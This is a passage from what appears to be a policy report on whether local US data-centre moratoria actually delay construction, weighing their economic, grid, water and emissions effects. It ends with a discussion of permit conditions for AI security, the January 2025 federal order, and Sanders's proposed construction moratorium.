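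Miklian's records are even less complete on when construction began. Of the 18 restricted projects that had started, 15 have no known start month, two started before the restriction and one started after it. A comparison over a full year would be fairer, but only 15 of the 487 projects with at least a year of follow-up had faced an early restriction.

Other flaws in the data could hide a real effect. Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, but most of the restrictions were adopted by cities, townships and villages, whose rules apply only within their own boundaries. If restrictions actually covered only half of the 110 projects and had no effect on the rest, an average gap of 7.9 points would mean a gap of about 16 points for the covered half. Exemptions cause a similar problem. The city of Independence exempted a project by the computing company Nebius that was already under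 review, but Miklian counts it as restricted. Without that project, the estimated gap widens slightly to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

### Restrictions that came before any protest

Miklian then divided the 110 projects by whether anyone had recorded an action against data centres in the county before its first restriction.

| Group of projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Adjusted difference from the other projects |
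|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction, earlier protest on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, no earlier protest on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.2 points |
| Other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |

Miklian expected the largest gap where residents had organised, but found the opposite. The two restricted groups differ by 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

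One possible reason is that a permit application gives residents a specific project to oppose. By the time they have organised and persuaded the council to act, a moratorium that covers only new applications may come too late to stop the project. A council that acts before anyone protests may catch projects earlier.

But gaps in the records could produce the same pattern. Researchers are likely to miss both protests and construction starts in counties with little news coverage, so these counties would seem to have few of either. The protest data are also poor. When language models checked 100 entries from a tracker of opposition groups, the source excerpts fully supported the named group in seven cases and partly supported it in ten. The result justifies studying councils that act early, but it is weak evidence that acting early stops projects.

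### Where the abstract goes further than the tables

The abstract and introduction give a stronger impression of what restrictions achieve than the rest of the paper does. In the abstract, Miklian describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighbouring counties, but later calls the main test of this effect inconclusive. In that test, a county was 5.8 percentage points more likely to adopt its first restriction in a given month if a neighbour that shared an opposition group had recently adopted one. The interval runs from −1.2 to 12.7, and the estimate is based on five adoptions.

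The introduction describes restrictions adopted within six months as more effective at halting construction than later ones. The regressions don't test this, because the comparison group mixes projects that faced a late restriction with projects that faced none.

Among counties with enough follow-up, 11 of the 82 with documented local coverage adopted a restriction in the five months after the announcement month, compared with 10 of the 82 without it. These similar rates don't support Miklian's further conclusion that residents are more likely to succeed where local media are strong. Local coverage probably still helps people learn about a project in time to attend a hearing.

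### An audit of individual projects

SemiAnalysis instead checked the projects one by one. In September 2026 it estimated that 1.5 of roughly 20 GW faced a delay. By mid-October the figure was about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, in three projects, excluding the Texas state pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The share facing a delay had risen from about 7.5% to 11% in a month, but the projects are so large that adding a single one could account for the change.

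Most projects were unaffected because of their location, the permits they needed or their timing. A city's pause doesn't apply to land outside the city. A pause on rezoning doesn't affect a developer whose land already has the right zoning, and vested rights may protect a project that has advanced further. A six-month pause may also end before a developer needs the approval. Barkin and colleagues report that most of the capacity either was already protected or would not need the affected approval until the pause was over.

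Together, these gaps can leave a restriction with little to delay. Suppose developers plan 2,000 MW in and around a city that pauses rezoning for a year. If 600 MW is outside the city limits, 900 MW is already zoned and 350 MW won't need a rezoning decision for another 18 months, the pause can delay only the remaining 150 MW, or 7.5% of the total. A newspaper could still accurately report that the city had paused data centres in an area with 2,000 MW of plans.

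SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a Datacenter Industry Model that tracks more than 5,000 facilities, and only paying customers get the full project-level detail, so outsiders can't easily check the audit. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defended the firm's forecast that the world would add 50 GW in 2027. Widespread delays from local restrictions would make that forecast look wrong. As noted earlier, the firm can also gain if the risk looks large, so its incentives don't all favour a low estimate.

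Even so, an audit of this kind addresses cause more directly than a regression does, because it identifies the approval a project still needs and assesses whether the restriction will delay the project. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues made a similar case for reading individual filings instead of repeating headline estimates of cancelled capacity. The audit's main weakness is that it only predicts delays, and only for projects already planned. It misses any campus that a developer decided not to propose, and nobody will know whether its predictions were right until 2027 or later.

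### Why Data Center Watch's total is so much larger

Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). Its total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

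These figures seem to contradict the SemiAnalysis audit, but the two groups count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130bn |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | Capacity in local moratorium areas that is likely to be late | 3 projects, 2.3 of 21 GW |
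| Miklian, October 2026 | Cancelled projects in counties with an early restriction | 24 of 110, with the restriction first in 8 |
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | Projects due in 2026 that will be late for any reason | 30–50% of 140 projects |

Data Center Watch counts projects affected by any kind of local opposition, such as a lawsuit or a refused rezoning, even if no moratorium applies to them. Its total also combines blocked and delayed projects, so a project that loses two months to a postponed hearing could add as much as one that its developer abandons. Data Center Watch's earlier two-year summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion.

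The total is also hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's figure because it is in dollars rather than gigawatts. At the earlier estimate of $50 billion for a fully equipped gigawatt, $130 billion would buy 2.6 GW, close to the 2.3 GW in the audit. If the announced values leave out the chips, each gigawatt would cost about $15 billion, and the same sum would buy nearly 9 GW. Developers announce both kinds of figure, and Data Center Watch sells its project-level data instead of publishing it, so outsiders can't tell which conversion is right.

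A single large campus can greatly change a quarterly dollar total. Data Center Watch put the total for the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, well over half of the total for that year. Comparing consecutive quarters is therefore a poor way to judge whether opposition is becoming more effective.

Even the number of restrictions varies by source. The newsletter Interconnected listed 183 active local moratoria in August 2026, up from 55 in April. The SemiAnalysis audit covered more than 300 in October. Miklian's figure of 603 includes other kinds of restriction and some that had expired, and its source had flagged 234 of them for further checking.

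None of these totals measures how much less the country built, because opponents can stop a record number of projects in the same year that developers finish a record number. Sightline Climate found that data centre additions reached a record in 2025 and expected 2026 to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

### Birmingham, Loudoun County and Nashville

Birmingham's city council adopted a 180-day pause in March 2026, but it exempted the projects people were worried about: an expansion by the operator DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, both already in permitting. Miklian notes that the vote therefore did nothing for residents who wanted to stop either project, though it gave them time to influence later ones.

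A fair test of the pause would be based on what developers filed after it, including whether applications clustered just under Birmingham's 20 MW threshold. If both exempt projects open on time, that wouldn't show the pause failed, because the council never applied it to them.

Loudoun County has tightened its rules in stages, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one change. When the county ended by-right approval in March 2025, it exempted applications submitted before 12 February that year if the buildings would be more than 500 feet from homes. McGuireWoods reports that developers had to pursue these projects diligently and could not enlarge a building by more than 5%. Loudoun could therefore keep adding data centres for years under approvals that predate the change, so continued construction would not show that the new rule had failed.

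In September 2026 the county board considered putting an expiry date on 23 of these exempt projects but delayed the vote to get legal advice, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*. On 17 November it voted seven to one, with one abstention, to pause new applications for data centres and electrical substations. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian trade report, adds that the exempt projects kept their simpler route to approval. The county had 33 applications under way, 20 of which included a data centre.

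The board backdated the pause to 15 September. This is probably why Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, reports a 12-month pause, while Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports 10 months. The delay may last longer than either, since officials expect to need several more months after September 2027 to clear the backlog.

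Backdating also affects the apparent order of events. In October Amazon dropped its plan, which residents and elected officials had fought, to build data centres on a former university campus in Ashburn (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). The cancellation came before the board voted for the pause but after the pause's effective date, so a researcher who used the effective date might wrongly credit the pause with stopping the project. Data Center Watch could reasonably count the project as blocked by opposition, while an audit limited to moratoria could reasonably leave it out.

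The best comparison for Loudoun is probably neighbouring Prince William County, because developers there want much the same power lines and fibre. Prince William kept automatic approval until September 2026 (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*), so for about 18 months developers had it there but not in Loudoun. A researcher could compare new applications in the two counties during that period. The last six months are less reliable, because Prince William had already proposed the change and developers may have hurried to file.

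Loudoun's pause may not survive a legal challenge. The county had earlier told residents on its website that it had no legal authority to impose a moratorium, because Virginia law requires the board to consider each application on its merits. An industry group warned the board that the pause would provoke lawsuits. If a court cancelled the pause after three months, a study that assumed it lasted a full year would underestimate its monthly effect.

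Nashville's pause ended in new zoning rules. Councils adopt most local moratoria to gain time to write standards and seldom intend a permanent ban, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). A study that stopped when Nashville's pause expired would miss the most lasting result, because the new rules apply to later projects. A better study would compare the size, location and approval rate of applications before the pause with those under the new rules. A count of delayed projects would miss the improvement if developers went on to build just as much in more suitable places.

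### The ballots of 3 November 2026

Local vote results on data centres have been much more consistent than the evidence on construction. Miklian found 42 questions about data centres on local ballots on 3 November 2026, in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. The side that wanted to reject or restrict data centres won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

The abstract misleadingly describes the vote results as the rejection of "all 42 data center proposals". In 29 of the questions, officials or campaigners asked voters to support restrictions, and voters agreed. Only 13 questions were about approving or endorsing development. Ten of the 42 votes were advisory, so officials can ignore them.

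Opposition was strong in both Republican and Democratic areas. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024 and nine Democratic. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, 79.7% of voters took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did.

These results are good evidence that local restrictions are popular where they are put to a vote. They can't show how a typical American county would vote, because ballot questions tend to appear where people are already arguing about a project. The votes are also far too recent to have changed what developers built. The four rezonings that voters rejected in Wilmington, Ohio, may be the most useful cases to follow. Each vote had a known date and applied to particular land, so researchers can find out whether the developer gave up, applied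 again or moved to another site.

### What an official should track

Officials can avoid many of these problems by collecting a few records from the start.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Megawatts that will need the restricted approval before the measure ends | The most capacity that the measure could directly delay |
| Each project's expected opening date and slowest remaining step | Whether a later delay came from the measure, the grid or missing equipment |
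| New applications each month, including those just below the size limit or just outside the boundary | Whether developers stayed away, hurried to file or avoided the rule |
| Withdrawals, with the date, the stated reason and the developer's next site | Whether a project ended or moved |
| The same figures for a similar place without the measure | What would probably have happened anyway |
| Peak electricity demand, water use or noise, depending on the aim | Whether the problem got smaller |
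| New standards adopted, and how many later projects meet them | Whether officials made use of a pause |

Officials should record the expected opening dates before they vote. After the vote, the developer and a council that wants to look effective both have a reason to say the restriction caused a delay, even if the delay began with a late transformer. The utility can often provide an independent date, because it knows when it expects to connect each site.

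Where to measure a restriction's effect depends on what the restriction is meant to do. A county that wants less noise can measure it at the nearest homes, but one that wants to protect the grid needs figures for the whole local network.

Officials also need to keep counting applications and openings after a pause ends. Large sites take up to two years to build, so the effect of a missed approval in 2026 might not show up in openings until 2028. A burst of applications when the pause ends would suggest developers had waited, while a lasting drop would suggest they had gone elsewhere or lost interest. The records of withdrawals and developers' next sites can help officials tell whether developers moved or lost interest.

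Planning staff should fill in the first row of the table first, because it takes the least work. They can list the known projects, strike out those that are exempt or outside the boundary, and check when the others will need a decision. If a one-year pause would delay few or no projects, the council can choose a longer period or a different permission to withhold before adopting it.

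## Weighing what steering gains against what it delays or displaces

A restriction can change where developers build and still leave people worse off. An official judging a restriction should compare its results with what would have happened without it, separately for the place the project leaves, the place it goes to, and the country or world as a whole.

Officials can use the wider account to avoid counting a transfer as a gain. When a data centre moves from one county to another, its property tax moves too, but the national total stays about the same. Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, so it belongs only in the wider account. Noise matters only near the site, and the total harm depends on how many people live there.

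Suppose county A, on the edge of a Texas city, pauses rezoning, and the developer of a 300 MW data centre moves to B, a rural county in the same state. The site would have used grid power in A, but the wait for a connection is long in B, so the developer builds its own gas plant. The buildings and power equipment cost about $4.5 billion and the computers another $10.5 billion, by the earlier estimates. Opening a year sooner is worth about $1.6 billion to the owner.

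### Jobs and taxes

In a summary of recent studies, Ma reports that private employment rises by 3.5–5% in the five or six years after a county gets its first large data centre. In a county with 100,000 private jobs, that would be 3,500 to 5,000 extra jobs, far more than a data centre itself employs. Newer evidence suggests a much smaller effect.

The 3.5% figure comes from Yue and Zeng, whose results appear in Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. They also found that wages rose by 5%, but metropolitan counties got most of the benefit, and employment did not measurably rise elsewhere. Rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in specialist contractors from outside the county.

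The upper end of the range matches an estimate that Bahar and Wright have since revised. Their *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* found an employment gain of 4–5%, using about 770 facilities and comparing each host county with a weighted mix of counties that had grown in a similar way. Their update, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, compares about 1,500 facilities with 52 projects that developers announced and then cancelled. This comparison is fairer because developers had found both groups of places attractive. The update estimates a gain of roughly 100–200 jobs in a typical host county, no change in wages, and a 2–5% rise in home prices. It could still mislead if developers cancelled projects because the local economy or power supply was getting worse.

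In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) predict each county's data-centre growth from its distance to long-haul fibre and its urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. They find gains in jobs, businesses and income. But counties with many college-educated city dwellers in 1980 probably grew after 1995 for other reasons too. Another version of the paper uses terrain and access points to the fibre network instead, and still finds gains.

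Job forecasts based on input–output models can be much larger than a site's own workforce. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending. The totals don't subtract jobs the county would have had anyway.

For the 300 MW project, a reasonable guess is that A loses 100–200 permanent jobs and B gains fewer than 100. Construction employs more people, but only for a short time. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 workers at the peak of construction and now has more than 300 operating jobs.

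Tax revenue may matter more to a county than jobs. At an illustrative property tax rate of 1%, the buildings and power equipment would bring in $45 million in the first year. B would keep all of that only if it offered no tax break. Brookings puts incentives at about 2% of construction investment in counties where large technology companies build their own sites, which would be $90 million here. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

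Most incentives go to firms that would have come anyway. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a summer research draft, cites the economist Timothy Bartik's estimate that incentives change about 12% of location decisions across all industries. At that rate, governments giving $90 million per project would spend about $750 million for each project the incentives attracted.

### Household power bills

Data centres can lower or raise household bills, depending largely on whether the network has spare capacity. Suppose a utility's lines and power stations cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre uses another billion kilowatt-hours and needs no new equipment, the average falls to 9.1 cents. If it needs new equipment costing $200 million a year and all customers share that cost, the average rises to 10.9 cents.

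*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5%, based on data centres built in the United States from 2015 to 2024. Yue and Zeng, however, found that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened, in the areas where they could measure the effect cleanly. Alvarez and colleagues also found increases, but they used the average price across all customers, which can rise even if households' own rates don't.

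Spare capacity has since become scarce in some regions. On the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings attributes about $8 billion of the increase, nearly two-thirds, to data centres. Prices from years when the grid had spare capacity are a poor guide to how another gigawatt of demand would affect prices there now.

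*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, totalling 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, the projects add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs, or about $197 a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this and transmission charges for the rest. The increase falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants near the data centres, and rises to 1.87 cents if data centres don't share the cost of transmission.

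The 300 MW project's proportional share is about $1.50 per household a year. Because most of that comes through the wholesale market, A's residents would save very little by sending the project to another site on the same grid. Regulators can protect them better by deciding who pays for new lines and by getting power plants built in time.

### Water and emissions

The share of a river's available flow that a data centre would use depends heavily on the site. In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) compare a 250 MW data centre across American rivers. In a drought, it would take almost none of the available flow at The Dalles, Oregon, but about 43% at Phoenix. A 300 MW site there would take about 51%, and they calculate that the river could support only 175 MW.

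Local pipes and treatment works can lack capacity even when the river has enough water. Across ten American sites, the water that a data centre evaporates on its busiest day ranges from 0.2% to 134% of what the local utility can deliver. Lebanon, Indiana, needs about six years to expand its system enough to supply a Meta campus in full. Moving a project from a city to a rural area could therefore make it a much bigger burden on the local water system, because rural utilities usually have less capacity.

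A 360 MW gas plant in Abilene, Texas, and its backup generators have permission to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). The developer says the turbines will provide only backup power. As a rough estimate, B's plant would emit about 1.1 million tons a year if it ran at 80% of 300 MW and emitted in proportion to the Abilene permit.

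| Effect of the move | County A | County B | Texas and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax at 1% | Loses about $45m in the first year | Gains up to $45m, less any tax break | Mostly a transfer |
| Permanent jobs | Loses about 100–200 | Gains fewer than 100 | Probably a small loss |
| Power bills | About $1.50 a year lower per household | The same, if B is on the Texas grid | The same for other Texas households |
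| Water | Avoids the demand | Takes on the demand | Depends on the two water systems |
| Greenhouse gases | No separate local effect | No separate local effect | About 1.1m tons, less what grid plants would have emitted |

Bills fall in this example because the project no longer uses the grid, although its demand for gas could push them up again. If grid plants would have emitted half as much to serve the site at A, the move adds about 550,000 tons a year. At $100 a ton, that is $55 million of harm, compared with $15 million in savings for ten million households. Officials would need to ask whether avoiding the noise, water use and loss of land at A, minus the same harms at B, is worth the $40 million difference. Each year gained or lost is worth $1.6 billion to the owner, which could easily outweigh all of these effects.

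### Moving computation to places with more power

Moving data centres can also reduce emissions. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models companies building them where power is plentiful and sending computing work there through fibre-optic cables. Annual emissions from new capacity in 2030 would fall by 37.9%, from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lower figure includes 13.1 million tonnes from sending the data.

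The baseline is building more power lines and on-site generation around today's data-centre hubs. In the alternative, a central planner chooses sites to minimise cost and the capacity left waiting for a connection, within limits on energy, water, land and fibre. The planner does not minimise carbon, but emissions still fall, mainly because some of the cheapest places also have clean power. Moving capacity from the United States to Canada saves 54.4 million tonnes, and moving it from central and western Europe to the Nordic countries saves 20.9 million.

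Qu and colleagues limit most services to a delay of 100 milliseconds. They allow 5 milliseconds for processing and 0.01 for each kilometre of the round trip, and assume that cables run 20% longer than the direct distance. The greatest distance between a user and a data centre is then

(100 − 5) ÷ (0.01 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

which puts Canada within reach of the whole United States. About 5% of the work, such as controlling robots, must stay local. Halving the permitted delay changes the results only slightly. The model sets no explicit limit on cable capacity and leaves out energy security and data security, which might stop a government from letting the work go abroad.

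Even this planner makes some choices that raise emissions. Moving capacity from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tonnes, because cheap land and other advantages outweigh a dirtier power supply. Real developers also want to open quickly. For the 300 MW project, a charge of $100 a ton on the gas plant's emissions would cost about $110 million a year, and opening one year sooner would cover almost 15 years of that charge.

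A pause at A may therefore send the project to whichever place approves a gas plant fastest. Quicker approvals helped Johor attract data centres, and some places advertise their light regulation. When xAI received a permit for gas turbines, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, credited the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment". No study has measured how often weak regulation decides a location, and places like Texas also attract developers with land and cheap gas. Even so, officials shouldn't cite the 37.9% as the likely result of a pause, because a pause gives developers no particular reason to choose Canada.

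### Gas turbines as a way round delay

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines, according to *Despite Protests, Elon Musk Secures Air Permit for xAI* (Taft, 2025). *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 of the turbines for six months before applying for an air permit, and that none had smog controls.

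Local officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said no such exemption applied to turbines, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency later said it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. On 2 July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines with equipment to cut nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender. Neighbours therefore got pollution controls only after about a year of uncontrolled emissions.

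xAI, now part of SpaceX, also installed turbines without permits at its plant across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator told it in July 2025 that the turbines there needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would stay less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026, when the site had at least 27 turbines with 495 MW of capacity. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

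The penalty is up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted every turbine as one violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. By the earlier estimate, a year's delay to 495 MW of data centres would cost $2.7 billion. A developer could therefore lose less money by breaking the rule and paying the fine than by accepting the delay, unless the court also made it switch off the turbines.

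In Texas, stricter grid rules gave developers another reason to generate their own power. University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*, an essay by the law professor Tracy Hester, says that many were already doing so to avoid the connection queue. The 2025 law that discouraged speculative applications also lets the grid operator order large users to cut their consumption in an emergency. A draft rule would require a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for the 300 MW project. A year's delay costs far more, so the long wait probably drives more developers off the grid than the deposit.

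Texas also grants some air permits for on-site power quickly. Backup generators can qualify for a "permit by rule", and smaller power plants for a "standard permit", without individual public notice or a hearing. The state reportedly permitted one 519 MW plant three weeks after its developer applied.

These routes have emissions limits, and developers often submit estimates just below them. Estimated nitrogen oxide emissions at one CyrusOne site were 249.1 tons a year, when 250 would have triggered a stricter review. Floodlight found that estimates for more than half of the 38 data centres it examined were just under a threshold. Other developers get permits for a small project and then expand it. The Abilene developers first got minor permits for ten turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied for 41 more turbines once the campus was under construction. By then, refusing the larger permit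 would have disrupted a project that people and companies already depended on.

Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reports in *Proposed Texas AI power plants could emit 287 million tons* that 32 proposed gas plants linked to AI data centres could together emit 287 million tons of greenhouse gas a year. GW Ranch, one of the biggest at 7.65 GW, has permission to emit up to 33 million tons. But many of these plants may never open. In mid-November, developers had permits for 24 GW of on-site gas plants in Texas but had built or started only about 3 GW, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026).

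Officials who slow grid connections should therefore review on-site power plants at the same time. They could assess the plant and the data centre as one project and count separate applications together, as Ireland does for grid connections. Orders to shut down unpermitted turbines also have to come quickly, because paying a fine years later may cost a developer less than waiting.

### The case against friction

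The most direct loss from delaying a data centre is its output. While the project waits, its owner loses money and its customers have less computing power or pay more for it. The strongest counterargument is that many pauses add little delay, because the grid connection would have taken as long anyway or the project can open elsewhere. This argument is much weaker for a national pause, which would leave developers nowhere else in the country to build.

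Opponents of a national pause also fear that the United States would fall behind China in AI. A county's pause poses little danger of this, because the project will probably stay in the country. If projects do leave, a move to the Arabian Peninsula would raise harder questions about who controls the computers than a move to Canada, a close ally. Qu and colleagues' model favours both regions. A government worried about rivals could speed up approvals for sites with few local harms instead of abandoning restrictions everywhere.

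Friction can also affect similar developers differently, depending on when they filed or whether officials like the project. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause because it had no exemption for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Exempting a named project risks favouritism, but without an exemption the state would have stopped a data centre that its neighbours wanted. Legislators could instead have exempted any project that met published conditions, such as a vote of local approval by a set date. Developers can design projects around fixed rules, as the 249.1-ton application shows, so officials still need some discretion.

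### The case for friction

A community that can delay a data centre has something to bargain with, because saving a year is worth so much to the developer. But this works only if the community has land or electricity that the developer can't easily find elsewhere. A rural county competing with dozens of others is more likely to end up offering a tax break. Neighbouring counties could strengthen their position by adopting the same conditions, or the state could set them for every county.

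Delay can also prevent mistakes that are hard to undo. Omaira Garcia, who lives beside the Abilene campus, told Floodlight that she learned of it only after construction had begun. The gas plant is now about 500 yards from her house. An earlier hearing might have led to a different site for the turbines or to added controls while such changes were still cheap.

Brookings argues that a moratorium is no substitute for oversight. A pause won't stop projects already under construction or reduce demand for computing, so officials need to use the time to collect data, make developers disclose more and agree protections for residents. In Texas, a former employee of the state's environmental regulator told Floodlight that it had a backlog of more than 1,400 enforcement cases and had resolved 39 in the past year. The agency denies that its enforcement is weak. If she is right, a one-year pause without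 more inspectors would mostly postpone the pollution by a year. But a pause can help create oversight, because developers who want it to end have a reason to accept new rules. Brookings supports using pauses to negotiate benefits and hold public meetings.

The argument from public consent is that people should have a say before someone builds a power plant beside their homes. Many clearly want that say, since voters chose restrictions in all 42 local ballot questions in November 2026. However, voters in one community can't consent on behalf of those in another. If one community refuses a project and the developer moves it to a Texas community where its gas plant qualifies for a permit without public notice, fewer people have a say than before. Texas could correct this by requiring notice and a hearing before a developer installs the first turbine of any gas plant that serves a data centre.

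## Using site approvals to serve AI safety and security

Most of the conditions discussed so far protect a data centre's neighbours, the electricity network or the climate. Some people also want to use site approvals to reduce the dangers of AI itself. Thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it without its developer's safeguards. Someone could use a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or a developer could lose control of a very capable model. Officials can set terms in an approval before the computers switch on, but those terms apply only to the site that needs the approval.

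### What a permit can and cannot reach

| Condition | How officials could check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locked server halls and vetted staff | Inspect the site before it opens | Theft over a network, or from another site with a copy of the model |
| Reports on the number of chips and their power use | Compare them with electricity meters and purchase records | What the chips are computing |
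| Access for inspectors | Visit without notice | Software, unless inspectors have the right and the skill to examine it |
| Power in stages | Hold back the next stage until the site passes a test | Changes after the last stage |

Releasing power in stages gives officials the most influence. Suppose a 1 GW campus opens in four stages of 250 MW, and officials test its security before each one. If the chips for a stage are in place and the site fails its test, each month of delay costs about $280 million by the earlier estimates. But officials have nothing left to withhold once the last stage is running, so the permit also needs a penalty for later breaches.

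The company that holds the permit is often a landlord, while its tenant controls the models. Officials would therefore have to require the landlord to include the permit's security terms in the lease.

Even a well-drafted permit applies only to a building. An AI company could train a model at a closely guarded campus and then copy the weights to 20 other sites to serve its customers. If a permit limited the size of training runs, the company could rent computers in another state. New conditions would also miss the computers that companies are using to train today's leading models, because sites that already have their approvals are exempt until they need something else, such as an expansion or a renewed air permit. Even then, an air regulator has to decide a renewal based on emissions.

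### The January 2025 order

President Joe Biden's order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), is the closest the United States has come to trying such conditions. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their land for "frontier" AI data centres, meaning ones able to develop a model about as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the sites, and each bid had to describe the training planned there and the proposed security measures, including controls on staff access.

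The departments were to put these terms in the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed:

- Security: The company had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered equipment, data and model weights.
- Testing: It had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on research and on evaluating its models for national-security and other significant risks.
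- Investors: It had to report who was financing the site and the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national-security grounds.
- Government use: It had to help assess what its models meant for national security and offer them to the government for that purpose.
- Clean power: It had to obtain enough new clean generation to match the site's electricity use hour by hour.
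- Costs: It had to pay market value for the land, as well as the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and eventual decommissioning.
- Chips and spare capacity: It had to buy some advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify them for use, and plan to offer spare computing to small firms.

The Defense Department also had a year to write rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them.

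These terms went further than a normal permit could, because the government would have been the landlord. The security and testing terms covered models that a company developed "in the course of work performed on the site", so they could still apply after the company moved a model off the site. But none of the lease terms let the government stop a training run or block a release. A company that disliked the terms could also build on private land.

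In return, agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, so that sites could be fully operational by the end of 2027. By the earlier estimate, opening a 1 GW site a year early is worth about $5.4 billion, so a developer might have accepted extensive security requirements in exchange. But the clean power requirement could have cancelled out much of the time saved. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* notes that the last American nuclear plant to open was seven years late and $17 billion over budget, and that licensing a hydropower project takes seven years on average. Developers would probably have had to rely on solar, wind and batteries. Matching power use with clean generation every hour is also much harder than meeting an annual target like Ireland's.

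The departments had achieved little under the order when it ended. It called for competitive bidding to open by 31 March 2025, but on 3 April the Energy Department only asked companies for information about 16 possible sites. Neither department appears to have chosen a winner by the 30 June deadline. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July, according to a note in the U.S. Code. His replacement order kept the offer of federal land and faster permits without a similar list of AI security terms. Since no data centre was built under Biden's terms, nobody knows whether developers would have accepted them or officials could have enforced them. If companies had signed leases, the terms could have outlasted the order, because a president can revoke an order more easily than a contract.

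### Halting construction until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to halt the construction of AI data centres to force a national decision on AI. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, would ban starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed new laws. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers.

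The pause would end only when Congress had met all of the following demands. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI and be protected from losing their jobs to it. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and nearby communities would have to be able to reject them. If Congress passed a strict AI safety law but did nothing about jobs, the pause would stay in place.

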